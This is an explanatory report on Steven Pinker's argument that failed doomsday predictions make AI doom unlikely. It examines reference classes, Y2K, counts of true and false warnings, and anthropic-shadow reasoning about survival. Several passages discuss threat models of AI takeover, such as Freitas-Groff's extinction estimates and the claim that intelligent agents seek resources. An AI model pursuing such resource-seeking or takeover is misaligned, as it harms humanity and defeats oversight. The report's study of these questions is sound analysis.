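# Steven Pinker's argument from failed doomsday predictions, applied to AI

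## Pinker's argument from failed predictions of doom

Steven Pinker is a psychologist at Harvard University. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argues that human life has become longer, richer and safer since the eighteenth century. In the chapter "Existential Threats", he responds to the objection that all this progress could still end in a catastrophe, including one caused by AI. He thinks the fear of an AI catastrophe is mostly misplaced, partly because people have been announcing the end of the world for thousands of years and it has not ended. This report uses "the track-record argument" to mean the argument that a new prediction of doom deserves less belief because past ones failed.

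The reasoning is much older than worries about computers. In the book's next chapter, *The Future of Progress*, Pinker quotes the historian Thomas Macaulay, who conceded in 1830 that nobody could prove the pessimists of the day wrong. "But so said all before us," he added, "and with just as much apparent reason." In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, a reply to a blogger who had challenged him to a debate, Pinker (2026) still calls most of the AI doom scenarios preposterous.

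An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A credence is how strongly a person believes a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, so someone with a credence of 0.1 in extinction by AI thinks the odds are nine to one against it. A base rate is how often something happens in a group of comparable cases, called the reference class. To estimate the chance that a house will burn down this year, an insurer looks at the fraction of similar houses that burned in earlier years. The similar houses are the reference class, and the fraction is the base rate. Insurers have a fairly good idea which houses to count, but much of the dispute over Pinker's argument comes from disagreement about which predictions of doom to count.

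### What the chapter argues

Pinker starts by arguing that false alarms about nonexistent or greatly exaggerated dangers "can themselves be catastrophic." Fear of a mythical "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that Saddam Hussein might have been developing. And people who think humanity is finished may stop trying. Pinker cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most respondents who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that they should focus on looking after themselves and their loved ones.

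None of this tells anyone how likely doom is. If a belief makes people reckless or miserable, that is a reason to be careful about spreading it, and no reason at all to think it false. Pinker grants the point himself: people's emotions are irrelevant, he writes, if the risks are real. The costs matter for deciding what to do. Suppose that acting on a warning saves an amount L if the danger is real and wastes an amount C if it isn't. Someone with credence p in the danger should then act when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C. Iraq and the missile gap are evidence that C can be huge, and a bigger C means that a government needs a higher p before it acts. They leave p where it was. (L is also huge when the danger is extinction, so the bar may stay low anyway.)

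Pinker then turns to past predictions of doom, from those of the Hebrew prophets and the Book of Revelation to those of psychics, televangelists and men with sandwich boards. He compares these predictions with stories in which people are punished for technological pride, a plot that AI doom shares and that is much older than computers. His examples include Prometheus, Icarus, Faust, Frankenstein's monster, and more than 250 Hollywood films about the end of the world.

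Pinker's criticism extends to scientists. In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science adaptation of the chapter's pages on AI, he remarks that romantics and Luddites used to warn about pollution and overpopulation, while the newer warnings often come from scientists and technologists. He mentions the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who warned in 2003 that particle collider experiments could destroy the Earth.

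His main example is the Y2K bug. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so at midnight on January 1, 2000, old software would take the new year for 1900. Experts warned that bank balances would be wiped out, planes would crash and missiles would launch, and the world spent about a hundred billion dollars on reprogramming. Pinker, a former programmer, doubted the warnings. He was in New Zealand at midnight, and nothing happened. He compares the people who took credit for this to a salesman of elephant repellent, because many countries and small businesses that had not prepared had no problems either. Critics dispute this account of the repairs.

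Pinker then turns to AI. In an adaptation of the chapter published in the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail* in 2018, he writes that some threats strike him as "the 21st-century version of the Y2K bug," and the one he names is annihilation by AI. He had made the comparison earlier in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (Pinker, 2015), where he wrote that the fear of computers running amok was closer to Y2K than to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. In both pieces, he immediately follows the comparison with direct arguments about AI, chiefly that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate.

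Pinker also qualifies the argument more than people who repeat it usually do. He writes that no one can promise a cataclysm will never happen, and that the Y2K panic does not show that every warning is a false alarm. He groups AI annihilation with Y2K. He considers mass starvation and the exhaustion of resources less fanciful, but says that better farming, smaller families and rising prices for scarce materials have reduced these threats. He calls climate change and nuclear war "real and nowhere near being solved." A year later, in *Enlightenment Wars* (2019), he still maintained that progress does not mean readers should stop worrying.

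### Frequency or bias?

There are two arguments here, and Pinker runs them together.

One argument, from frequency, is that predictions of doom nearly always fail, so predictions of AI doom will probably fail too. The other, from bias, is that human psychology and the prestige of pessimism would produce such predictions whether or not the danger was real, so they are very weak evidence of danger.

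These do different work. Think of a smoke alarm that goes off every time someone makes toast. When it rings, you should not panic. But you also shouldn't conclude that your house is *less* likely to be on fire than it was a minute ago. You are back where you started, and you have to go and look in the kitchen. In terms of probability, the odds of a danger after a warning equal the odds before it, multiplied by this ratio:

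(chance of the warning if the danger is real) ÷ (chance of the warning if it isn't)

If the bias version is right, the ratio is close to 1 and the warning changes nothing. So the bias version can give you a reason to disregard a warning, but you need other information to show that the danger is small. The frequency version is more ambitious, because it is supposed to give you the low probability directly, from the share of past predictions that came true.

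On balance, the text supports the bias version of Pinker's argument, with the failed predictions as its main evidence. In the book's most explicit sentence, Pinker points to "the sheer number of false predictions," noting that the political scientist John Mueller has collected more than seventy, with deadlines spread over several decades. From this he infers that forecasters "are biased toward scaring people." The Y2K passage also ends on bias, with a reminder that people are vulnerable to "techno-apocalyptic delusions." Elsewhere he relies on frequency alone. *The Future of Progress* notes that nuclear terrorism has never happened despite forty years of expert predictions, and in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker writes that events keep refuting dark predictions about technology. But he never calculates a failure rate and applies it to AI.

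### Counting the failures

It is unclear whether failed predictions of doom can show that forecasters exaggerate, because survival doesn't refute someone who gave doom a 10 percent chance. Pinker admits this about probabilistic predictions in general. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, Mueller (2026) jokes that if everyone is still here in ten years, AI alarmists can announce that they were 90 percent right.

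Many failed predictions can be stronger evidence than one. Suppose seventy people each gave a 10 percent chance to a different, unrelated disaster. The chance that none of the disasters would happen is 0.9 multiplied by itself seventy times, or about 1 in 1,600. If none did happen, it is much easier to believe that the forecasters' numbers were too high. I think the appeal to "sheer number" is right about this, but it depends heavily on the disasters being unrelated. If all seventy people were warning about the same nuclear war, then by their own forecasts there was a 90 percent chance that all the warnings would fail together, so seventy failures are hardly better evidence than one.

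Mueller's 2026 essay also lists failed predictions of catastrophe, all by eminent people. After the First World War, a British prime minister declared that the next war would wipe out European civilization. After the Second, H. G. Wells wrote that the end of "everything we call life" was close and that nobody could evade it. The ambassador Joseph Grew thought a war with the Soviet Union was as certain as anything in this world, and the historian Arnold Toynbee thought the war of 1939–45 was not yet the climax. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau saw the world moving "ineluctably" toward a strategic nuclear war that nothing could prevent. Several of these people were certain, and their errors help Pinker's argument by showing that learning and reputation are poor protection against this kind of mistake.

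The list is weaker as a count of failed predictions. Nearly every entry concerns war between great powers, so the entries look more like repeated warnings about one danger than warnings about many. Grew and Toynbee predicted terrible wars, which would fall short of human extinction. Mueller also looked specifically for failures, and a list that leaves out the warnings that came true can't show how often warnings fail.

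Nuclear war also poses a problem for the argument. Mueller's essay lists more failed predictions about nuclear war than about any other danger, yet Pinker still considers it a real threat and wants the arsenals cut to zero. He evidently doesn't think that Morgenthau's failed prediction made the bombs harmless. A string of failed predictions therefore can't show that AI is a false alarm like Y2K, and Pinker has to rely on his direct arguments about AI to show that.

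### Does the argument yield a number?

A probability estimated from Mueller's collection depends on whether we count forecasts or separate dangers. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a chance from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the tally. With seventy failures and no successes, the rule gives the next prediction a 1 in 72 chance of coming true, or about 1.4 percent. If the seventy forecasts concerned only ten separate dangers, and we count each danger once, the rule gives 1 in 12, or about 8 percent, which is not far from the 10 percent that Mueller calls extravagant.

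Pinker offers no base rate for doom, and by his own account he shouldn't. He writes that nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes, so a stated probability for a rare event in a complex system is "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence." He says the same of statistical curves that researchers fit to past wars or cyberattacks, because the data on the most extreme events are too scattered to estimate from.

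Pinker can still compare past forecasts with what happened, because forecasts, unlike extinctions, are plentiful and can be checked without rerunning history. If they fail far more often than the forecasters' confidence implied, readers should trust the next forecaster less. How much less is a matter of judgment, and the record doesn't establish the true probability of disaster. Pinker overreaches a little when he refers to exotic scenarios with "minuscule or unknown probabilities," because his skepticism about numbers is a reason to call the probabilities unknown, not minuscule.

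In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, Torres, who studies existential risk, disputes that human extinction is "highly improbable." Torres cites an informal survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in which the median expert put the chance of extinction before 2100 at 19 percent. Pinker could fairly answer that this figure is one more readout, but he would still have no better estimate to offer.

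### Why the alarms keep coming

The bias version needs an explanation of why people would keep predicting doom without good grounds. Pinker described two psychological explanations to the Harvard Gazette in 2018. Negativity bias is the tendency to feel losses more keenly than gains and to dwell on what could go wrong. Availability bias is the tendency to judge a risk by the episodes that come to mind instead of by representative data. He also adds a social incentive, since spreading fear makes people look serious and responsible, while staying calm makes them look naive.

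All of this is plausible, but the book has little evidence on whether it describes the specialists who worry about AI. Torres looked up the pages that Pinker cites for the claim that these biases inflate estimates of extreme risk, and found a discussion of the statistics of terrorist attacks that mentions neither bias. Torres also points out that scholars of existential risk write about such biases constantly, and that other biases push estimates down. In a 2015 essay, Pinker concedes that experts have "comically dismissed" advances that soon arrived, though he adds that they have also heralded many that never did.

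Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 essay by Ben Landau-Taylor, gives a better account of the recurrence. He argues that people started to believe technology was about to destroy civilization just after the First World War. The early Industrial Revolution produced no such fear. In the 1860s some intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took almost no notice. After 1918 the fear was widespread, and it has since moved from bombing to nuclear fallout, overpopulation, pollution, nuclear winter, global warming and now AI.

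Landau-Taylor finds that predictions of doom follow much the same course each time. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilization if it went far enough, and their logic is usually sound. Some of them then argue, on much looser assumptions, that it could happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists drop the caveats. The public loses interest after twenty or thirty years, and nobody formally retracts the prediction. The weak step is from "possible" to "soon," and he thinks elaborate models help to hide it. In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) makes a similar complaint about computer forecasts, from the population models of the 1970s to present-day predictions about AI, arguing that charts and simulations make them look more objective than they are.

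This strengthens Pinker's case, because a reader then knows which step of a new prediction to check. But it also undercuts part of his story. If people have had the same biases since the Hebrew prophets, those biases cannot explain why popular fear of technology took off in 1918 and not in 1860. Landau-Taylor sets the older religious movements apart because their members expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia, not machines to bring ruin. On his account, the predictions from Revelation to AI belong to two separate traditions, and the one that matters for AI is about a century old.

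He also acknowledges limits to what the pattern can prove. Each prediction has its own reasoning, he writes, and people should judge it on its technical merits. The failure of the popularizers' vivid scenarios may have little bearing on the more rigorous case behind them. He asks anyone who predicts doom to give a complete argument, including why it will happen soon.

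## Which past predictions should AI warnings be compared with?

The failed predictions Pinker cites come from sources as varied as the Hebrew prophets and the experts who warned about Y2K. His critics object that these are different kinds of prediction with different records, so the estimated chance that AI warnings are right depends on which ones he counts. Comparing AI warnings with prophecies of the Last Days would suggest that they are almost certainly wrong, while comparing them with warnings about drugs and pesticides would give them a decent chance of being right, and neither estimate uses any evidence about AI itself.

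### Four kinds of warning

Religious prophecies have the worst record, with thousands of years of failures. In *A Detailed Critique* (2019), Émile (then Phil) Torres objects that Pinker keeps moving between prophecies and scientific warnings, although prophets rely on revelation and scientists rely on evidence that other people can check. Torres is right if the prophecies are meant to supply a failure rate, because a failed prediction based on the Book of Revelation mostly shows that Revelation is a poor guide to dates.

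The prophecies are more relevant to the bias version of the argument, because they show how readily people believe in doom without evidence. Pinker supports this version by quoting the political economist Eric Zencey on the "seduction in apocalyptic thinking." When Torres asked Zencey about the quote, he complained that people use it to suggest he doubts the ecological crisis. Pinker defended himself in an email that the biologist Jerry Coyne published on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. He wrote that he had quoted Zencey only to show that such fears are seductive, and he agreed that a seductive fear can still be correct.

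Scientists' warnings of human extinction, such as Martin Rees's worry about particle colliders, are a much smaller group, but they resemble AI warnings in what they predict and who makes them. None of these warnings has come true.

Warnings of mass death have a mixed record. One British prime minister thought the next war would wipe out European civilization. Civilization survived, but the war came and killed tens of millions of people, so it is hard to say whether his prediction should count as right or wrong.

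Warnings about new technologies range from the silly to the plainly correct, and the standard example of a silly one is coffee.

### The coffeepocalypse

In 2024 Scott Alexander wrote an essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, about an argument he kept running into, which he called the "coffeepocalypse." It holds that AI will be fine because people once worried about coffee and coffee turned out to be fine. His usual answer is that people have also worried about things that did happen. He argues that one chosen example proves almost nothing, just as the fact that somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish doesn't show that AI is a fish.

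He then looks for a better argument underneath. Perhaps people mean that most technologies turn out well. But they also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. Perhaps they mean that the world never ends, so prophets of doom have a terrible record. But people who feared overpopulation expected many deaths, not everyone's, and Alexander thinks plenty of prophecies of mass death have come true. His examples are the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. (He doesn't say who predicted them, so they are weaker evidence about warnings than they look.)

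The coffee story may instead be a reminder of familiar moral panics, such as the one over violent video games. Alexander answers that people have also worried too little about many dangers, including tobacco and leaded gasoline, which both did enormous harm. The European Environment Agency includes lead in gasoline and second-hand smoke among the long-known hazards in its study of late responses to early warnings. Anyone who wants to use the panics as a guide has to show that they are more common than neglected dangers. Alexander describes showing this as somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle."

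Alexander also catches his own side making the same argument. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who worries about extinction, often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had thought this a helpful warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible, but he now admits it has the same form as the coffee argument. Rutherford's mistake refutes someone who is 100 percent certain, but hardly anyone is, and people have also been right to call some things impossible, such as perpetual motion.

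He thinks an example's value as evidence depends on how the speaker found it. A case picked at random would be slight evidence, but one that someone searched for is almost no evidence. Pinker's seventy-odd failed predictions are better evidence than one cup of coffee, but Mueller searched for them.

The question about AI is how often a danger turns out to be real once somebody has warned about it, so dangers that nobody noticed don't count. Tobacco does count, as a warning that came true and that people ignored. The blogger Algon33 would also include some of the mocked warnings among those that came true, because machines did put textile workers out of work and coffee houses did breed revolutionaries. Society survived both, so these warnings were at most half right.

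### Has anybody counted?

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University took 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology from 1948 to 1971, which an earlier researcher had listed, and checked how the warnings looked a generation later. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, J. W. Anderson's review of Mazur's book in Resources, reports that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. Warnings that came out of ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution were true more often than those from government agents or citizens' groups. The amount of hype around a warning was unrelated to whether it was true.

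Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), reviewed 88 cases that other writers had described as overreactions by regulators and concluded that only four were. About a third were real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. They counted a case as an overreaction only if a government had acted and later evidence gave high confidence that the danger wasn't there. They excluded a scare linking coffee to pancreatic cancer because no regulator had acted on it. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticized an earlier report of the same study, arguing that its criteria classified many highly uncertain risks as "real".

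Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and found that only four were false. This suggests that people who compile lists of failed warnings include many that didn't fail. It doesn't show how often warnings in general fail, because the sample included only alleged false alarms.

### Extinction warnings and Laplace's rule

The best reply to Alexander is that none of these successes is a success of the right kind. Tobacco and AIDS killed millions of people and left humanity intact. The people who warn of extinction by AI are predicting that everyone will die, and no prediction of that has ever come true. Alexander shows that overpopulation is a bad example of such a prediction, which is no objection to using the good examples. (A successful extinction warning would leave nobody to record it, so a score of zero is less impressive than it looks.)

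How low a probability does zero successes justify? Written as a formula, Laplace's rule puts the chance for the next case at

(successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

With no successes in 20 cases, this gives 1 in 22, or about 4.5 percent, which someone could get by counting only scientists' warnings of extinction. Adding centuries of prophecy could bring the count to 1,000 cases, still with no successes, and lower the estimate to about 0.1 percent. Mazur's 18 out of 31 gives 19 in 33, or 58 percent, but that is the chance that a warning is valid, and a warning can be valid without everyone dying.

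The rule assumes that every case has the same unknown chance p of coming true, that the cases are otherwise independent, and that before looking at the record we consider every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n failures, the weight on each value of p is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average value of p is 1 ÷ (n + 2). If street preachers and AI researchers don't share the same p, 980 failed predictions by preachers are no reason to lower the estimate for the researchers from 4.5 percent to 0.1 percent.

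### Several classes at once

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction within fifty years. He drew on several sets of past events to avoid relying entirely on one. He calls the exercise rough and the results a starting point.

| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
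| Extinctions after a more capable species arrives | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Serious defects in products | about 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

(For the species class, he also gives an average of 8.2 percent elsewhere in the document.)

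Freitas-Groff's overall estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and they average either 0.03 percent or about 4 percent. The lower average is a geometric mean, which gives tiny estimates much more influence. He puts the most weight on the species class, then on the other causes of extinction, and far less on the rest. But the averages for those first two classes differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so the result depends heavily on how he divides the weight between them.

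The same problem comes up within each class. About half of all species of large animals died out soon after humans arrived. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and as far as he knows the others caused no extinctions. So he also divides by eight and gets about 6 percent. Dividing by the 450 species of primate instead gives about 0.1 percent.

For inventions, he uses a formula close to Laplace's, (successes + 0.5) ÷ (cases + 1). With zero successes, meaning no extinctions, it gives about 6 percent for seven cases and about 0.6 percent for eighty. Counting inventions singly instead of in categories is therefore enough to move the estimate across nearly his whole range. Seven categories also rule out very little. By his calculation, even if each category of threatening invention had carried a 48 percent risk of extinction, there would still have been about a 1 percent chance of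 surviving them all.

He also estimates the share of humanity's present resources that AI would control, and gets averages of 16 to 26 percent. He thinks the risk of existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction, should lie between the figures for extinction and for control.

### Why the classes disagree

A commenter on the blog of the political writer Richard Hanania illustrates the disagreement with two base rates. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since agriculture killed humanity, which gives a base rate of about 0 percent. But in about a dozen cases a more intelligent human species succeeded an earlier one, and the earlier one always disappeared, which gives a base rate of about 100 percent. People on the forum LessWrong call this kind of dispute "reference class tennis." The second figure is less reliable than it sounds, because a species can also disappear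 by gradually evolving into its descendant, without being killed off. Freitas-Groff leaves such cases out.

The answers differ because AI is a new kind of thing, and each class of past cases resembles it in only some ways. AI is an invention, but earlier inventions didn't make plans. It may become a more capable competitor to humans, as humans were to mammoths, but AI is designed by the species it would compete with.

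A good reason to prefer a class is that its members share the mechanism that is supposed to make AI dangerous, and Freitas-Groff favors the species class for this reason. Most arguments for AI risk concern what intelligent beings generally do, such as seek resources, so they also predict what happened when humans met other animals. If Pinker is right that intelligence brings no wish to dominate, the species class loses most of its relevance and inventions look like the better comparison. The choice of class therefore depends on the same argument about AI that the base rate was supposed to help settle.

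Freitas-Groff still thinks the exercise is worth doing, because some reference classes are more plausible than others and a reader can see which ones a high or low estimate depends on. That seems right, since someone who gives AI extinction a 0.01 percent chance has to explain why the extinction of the mammoths isn't a relevant comparison.

### Was Y2K a false alarm?

Even after the comparison class is chosen, someone has to decide which of its warnings failed. An averted disaster, in which a real danger did not strike because people acted on the warning, looks at first glance just like a false alarm. Pinker tested the Y2K warnings by looking at how unprepared countries and small businesses fared, which is a good way to distinguish the two.

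In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) describes how little some countries prepared. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. Eastern Europe ignored the problem almost entirely. The United States and Australia planned to evacuate most of their embassy staff from some unprepared countries, but midnight passed across Europe without serious trouble. There had been earlier evidence too, because many organizations started their 2000 financial year during 1999. The consultants at Gartner expected about 35 percent of failures to come in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. No critical system had reportedly failed in 1999, so by that ratio none should have been expected to fail in 2000.

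The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem disagreed. In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), it judged that the spending had been necessary, though it found the calm abroad "somewhat surprising." It suggested that countries had made more repairs in the last two months than outsiders realized, that multinational companies had fixed systems in the countries where they worked, and that staff had been ready to run systems by hand. It also thought many problems had gone unreported. Its chairman, Robert Bennett, said that people overseas were "simply embarrassed," according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. The reported failures included an outage at Hong Kong's futures exchange and trouble with an American spy satellite system.

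The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated the work under United Nations sponsorship, adds that fixing a line of code cost a dollar or two in 1996 and later only a few cents. A country that spent little may therefore have repaired quite a lot, which weakens Pinker's test. Quiggin replies that Italy was full of computers, and that if late, cheap repairs were good enough, Australia should have waited too. But that objection shows only that Australia overspent, not that there was nothing to repair.

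None of these reviewers was neutral. The senators and the Center were reviewing their own work, and Quiggin had publicly dismissed the scare in 1999. None of them measured what the repairs prevented, and the Center concedes that the full extent of the threat "will never be known." Twenty-five years after the scare, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that he had found almost no serious peer-reviewed research on it. In the comments on that piece, he accepts that large organizations with critical systems needed the repairs. A reader there who had written software for medical laboratories remembers finding faults that would have affected a company serving millions of patients in Queensland.

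Torres fairly complains that the *New York Times* article Pinker cites on Y2K also mentions "legitimate concerns," which Pinker leaves out. Warnings about payrolls and laboratories were probably right, and the repairs probably averted a modest disaster. But the predictions of apocalypse, such as planes falling from the sky, were false alarms. They relied on failures in chips embedded in planes and power stations, and the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reports that tests in late 1999 pointed to a failure rate of 0.001 percent, down from earlier forecasts of 2 to 3 percent. Pinker is counting predictions of apocalypse, so he can keep Y2K on his list.

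Pinker treats the ozone hole differently, as a problem that people solved. Scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut their use. The publisher's description of Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* gives this as a case where scientists now broadly agree that the hazard was real. Pinker's test for Y2K wouldn't work here because there is no unprepared planet to compare with ours, so the evidence that the danger was real has to come from chemistry and measurement. The same would be true of extinction by AI, since no country could stay unprepared and show everyone else what would have happened.

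How we count averted disasters can change the base rate a great deal. Suppose that five out of twenty failed predictions were averted disasters. If we count them as failures, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 22, or 4.5 percent, chance that the next prediction is right. If we count them as real dangers, the chance is 6 in 22, or 27 percent. A government deciding whether to act needs the higher figure, because it estimates the chance of disaster if nobody acts.

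## What can human survival tell us about the risk of extinction?

If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. Ryan Briggs had argued, much as Pinker does, that people have often predicted that gods or other superior beings would end the world, and that this has never happened. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the blog Cold Button Issues, replied that living people can only ever notice the doomsday preachers who were wrong, so "for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job." Briggs accepted the point, perhaps too soon, and argued instead that stories of AI doom closely resemble prophecies of a messiah.

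An observation selection effect is a distortion that arises because some outcomes would leave nobody to observe them. If such an effect alone explains why we have never seen an extinction warning come true, that record gives no reason to think extinction unlikely, and it doesn't justify using Laplace's rule to estimate a probability of 4.5 percent or 0.1 percent.

### The anthropic shadow

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that life's survival on Earth for nearly 4 billion years can give us a false sense of security about how rare planet-killing events are. Even if something sterilized the average neighborhood of the universe every 10,000 years, any observers would still find themselves on a planet that had so far escaped.

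Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, put the worry into a formula. Suppose that in some stretch of the past a huge volcanic eruption had a chance P of happening, and that humanity had a chance Q of surviving it. Since we exist, either there was no eruption, which had a chance of 1 − P, or there was one and our ancestors lived through it, which had a chance of P × Q. So the chance that an eruption happened, given that we exist, is

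PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this comes to 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. The underlying chance, 50 percent, is 5.5 times as high. The gap grows as the eruptions get deadlier. If nobody could survive an eruption, survivors would find none in their past, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates of such events based on history. The anthropic shadow is the claim that this effect makes survivors underestimate the rate of deadly catastrophes.

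The 9 percent is the chance that a catastrophe happened in our past, given that we are here, while the 50 percent is the rate at which catastrophes naturally occur. Estimating future risk requires the second number. The formula correctly shows that survivors will find fewer catastrophes in their past than the underlying rate would suggest, but it doesn't follow that they should raise their estimates of that rate.

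### Survival is evidence too

Toby Crisford explained why in the comments on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*. In his example, you flip a biased coin hundreds of times, and each time it lands heads, there is some chance that you permanently paint a blue tile red. People who finish with a blue tile will, on average, have seen fewer heads than the coin's bias would predict. But they should still ignore the tile and estimate the bias by counting heads. A blue tile is also more likely when the coin rarely lands heads, and this exactly offsets the shortage of heads.

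Thomas (2024) makes the same argument about volcanoes in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. For example, suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11, life has a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption, and geologists find two eruptions in 22 periods.

- At the 1-in-2 rate, life lasts 22 periods about once in 515,000 tries. At the 1-in-11 rate, it does so about 15 percent of the time. Survival alone therefore favors the lower rate by about 79,000 to 1.
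- Survivors at the 1-in-2 rate would expect to find about two eruptions, while survivors at the 1-in-11 rate would expect fewer. Finding two therefore favors the higher rate, by about 15 to 1.
- Together, these favor the lower rate by about 5,000 to 1. Someone who counted two heads in 22 coin flips, with no extinction to worry about, would get the same odds.

The match is exact because, given two eruptions, the chance that life survived both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100, whether eruptions are common or rare. The figure of 5.5 shows how few eruptions survivors should expect if they already know the rate. It is the wrong correction for people trying to estimate the rate, because it leaves out the evidence from their own survival. Thomas calls this a form of base-rate neglect.

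Extinction warnings are the extreme case, because nobody would survive one that came true. Thomas compares this case to watching a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row. You should be confident that the chance of heads is close to zero. It is probably slightly above zero, but only because a probability can't be negative.

Much of the anthropic shadow's appeal comes from its resemblance to ordinary survivorship bias. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, it means little that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. But if the researcher had picked ten people when they were young, and all of them had reached 100, that would be strong evidence for the diet. To see which case ours resembles, Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian who would still be alive if life on Earth had ended, and Jack, an Earthling who wouldn't. They know the same history, and differ only in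 that Jill knows "I am Jill" and Jack knows "I am Jack." It is hard to see how that difference could bear on how often volcanoes erupt. So if Jill can treat Earth's survival as evidence that eruptions are rare, Jack can too.

### Twenty warnings

Suppose there have been 20 independent warnings of extinction. Either each had a 10 percent chance of coming true or each had a 0.1 percent chance, and we start with even odds between the two. The chance of surviving all 20 is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 0.122, if each warning had a 10 percent chance. It is 0.980 if each had a 0.1 percent chance. After surviving, our credence in the 10 percent hypothesis should be

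0.122 ÷ (0.122 + 0.980) = 0.11

That probability therefore falls from 50 percent to about 11 percent. If the next warning is of the same kind, its chance of coming true drops from about 5 percent to 1.2 percent. Someone who treats survival as guaranteed for any observer replaces both survival probabilities, 0.122 and 0.980, with 1, so their estimates stay at 50 percent and about 5 percent.

Pinker can therefore take some comfort from failed extinction warnings, provided that they resemble the warnings about AI. Twenty failures are decent evidence against a forecaster who keeps announcing a 10 percent chance of extinction, but almost no evidence against one who says 1 percent, which is still an enormous risk. Suppose we considered a 1 percent chance per warning and a 0.1 percent chance equally likely at the start. Surviving 20 warnings would lower our credence in the 1 percent hypothesis only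 from 50 percent to about 45 percent.

### What defenders of the shadow need

One way to defend the anthropic shadow argument is to claim that survival is never evidence, because nobody could observe the alternative. Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, tests this claim with a game of Russian roulette. There are two guns, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick a gun at random, pull the trigger and live. If surviving told you nothing about which gun you had picked, you would have no reason to prefer either gun for the next round. But players who keep the same gun survive both rounds in about half of games, compared with about one in 1,000 for players who swap. A reader, Jonas Moss, at first defended the claim that survival is never evidence, but later largely conceded.

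Rose (2024) shared Thomas's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in a post with the same title, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Will Howard objected that a player who must survive to reach a decision will always have misleadingly good evidence, but when he simulated his own counterexample, he found that ordinary updating gave the best strategy.

The other defense assumes there are many inhabited planets. With enough of them, somebody will survive somewhere however common catastrophes are, so it is no surprise that survivors exist. Whether this helps depends on how people should reason about being one observer among many, which philosophers have not settled. Some think you should reason as if you were picked at random from the observers in your world (the self-sampling assumption). Others also give more weight to worlds with more observers (the self-indication assumption).

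In a comment on Rose's post, Trammell considered a world that lasts at most two years, where the annual risk of extinction is equally likely to be one half or one tenth. Under both assumptions, surviving the first year lowers the credence in the higher risk from 50 percent to about 36 percent. When another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, added a second planet, the self-sampling figure rose to 38.5 percent. Trammell attributed this small difference to a separate puzzle, the doomsday argument, according to which you are more likely to be living now if few people will ever exist.

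The full shadow, which would keep the credence at 50 percent, requires you to treat yourself as a random pick only from observers at the same point in their planet's history as you. Crisford points out that nobody has defined "the same point" outside toy examples. He adds that Bostrom, a co-author of the original shadow paper, rejected the doomsday argument because its conclusion depends so heavily on which observers you include. Scott Alexander, in the discussion of Rose's post, concluded that the shadow might still hold, "with about as much weirdness as all the other anthropic paradoxes."

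Thomas's argument also depends on an assumption. He thinks that people should match their credence to a known chance even when the outcome affects how many people will exist. The alternative is to start by imagining that you have no idea which person you are, and then to learn it. If there might be 10 people or 100, learning that you are one particular person favors the smaller world by a factor of 10. Thomas admits that the point is controversial, but he sees no reason to give up ordinary reasoning about chance for such a bizarre starting point. That seems right, and anyone who thinks we should reason differently about a coin flip when it affects how many people will exist should have to justify that.

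### Disasters that leave survivors

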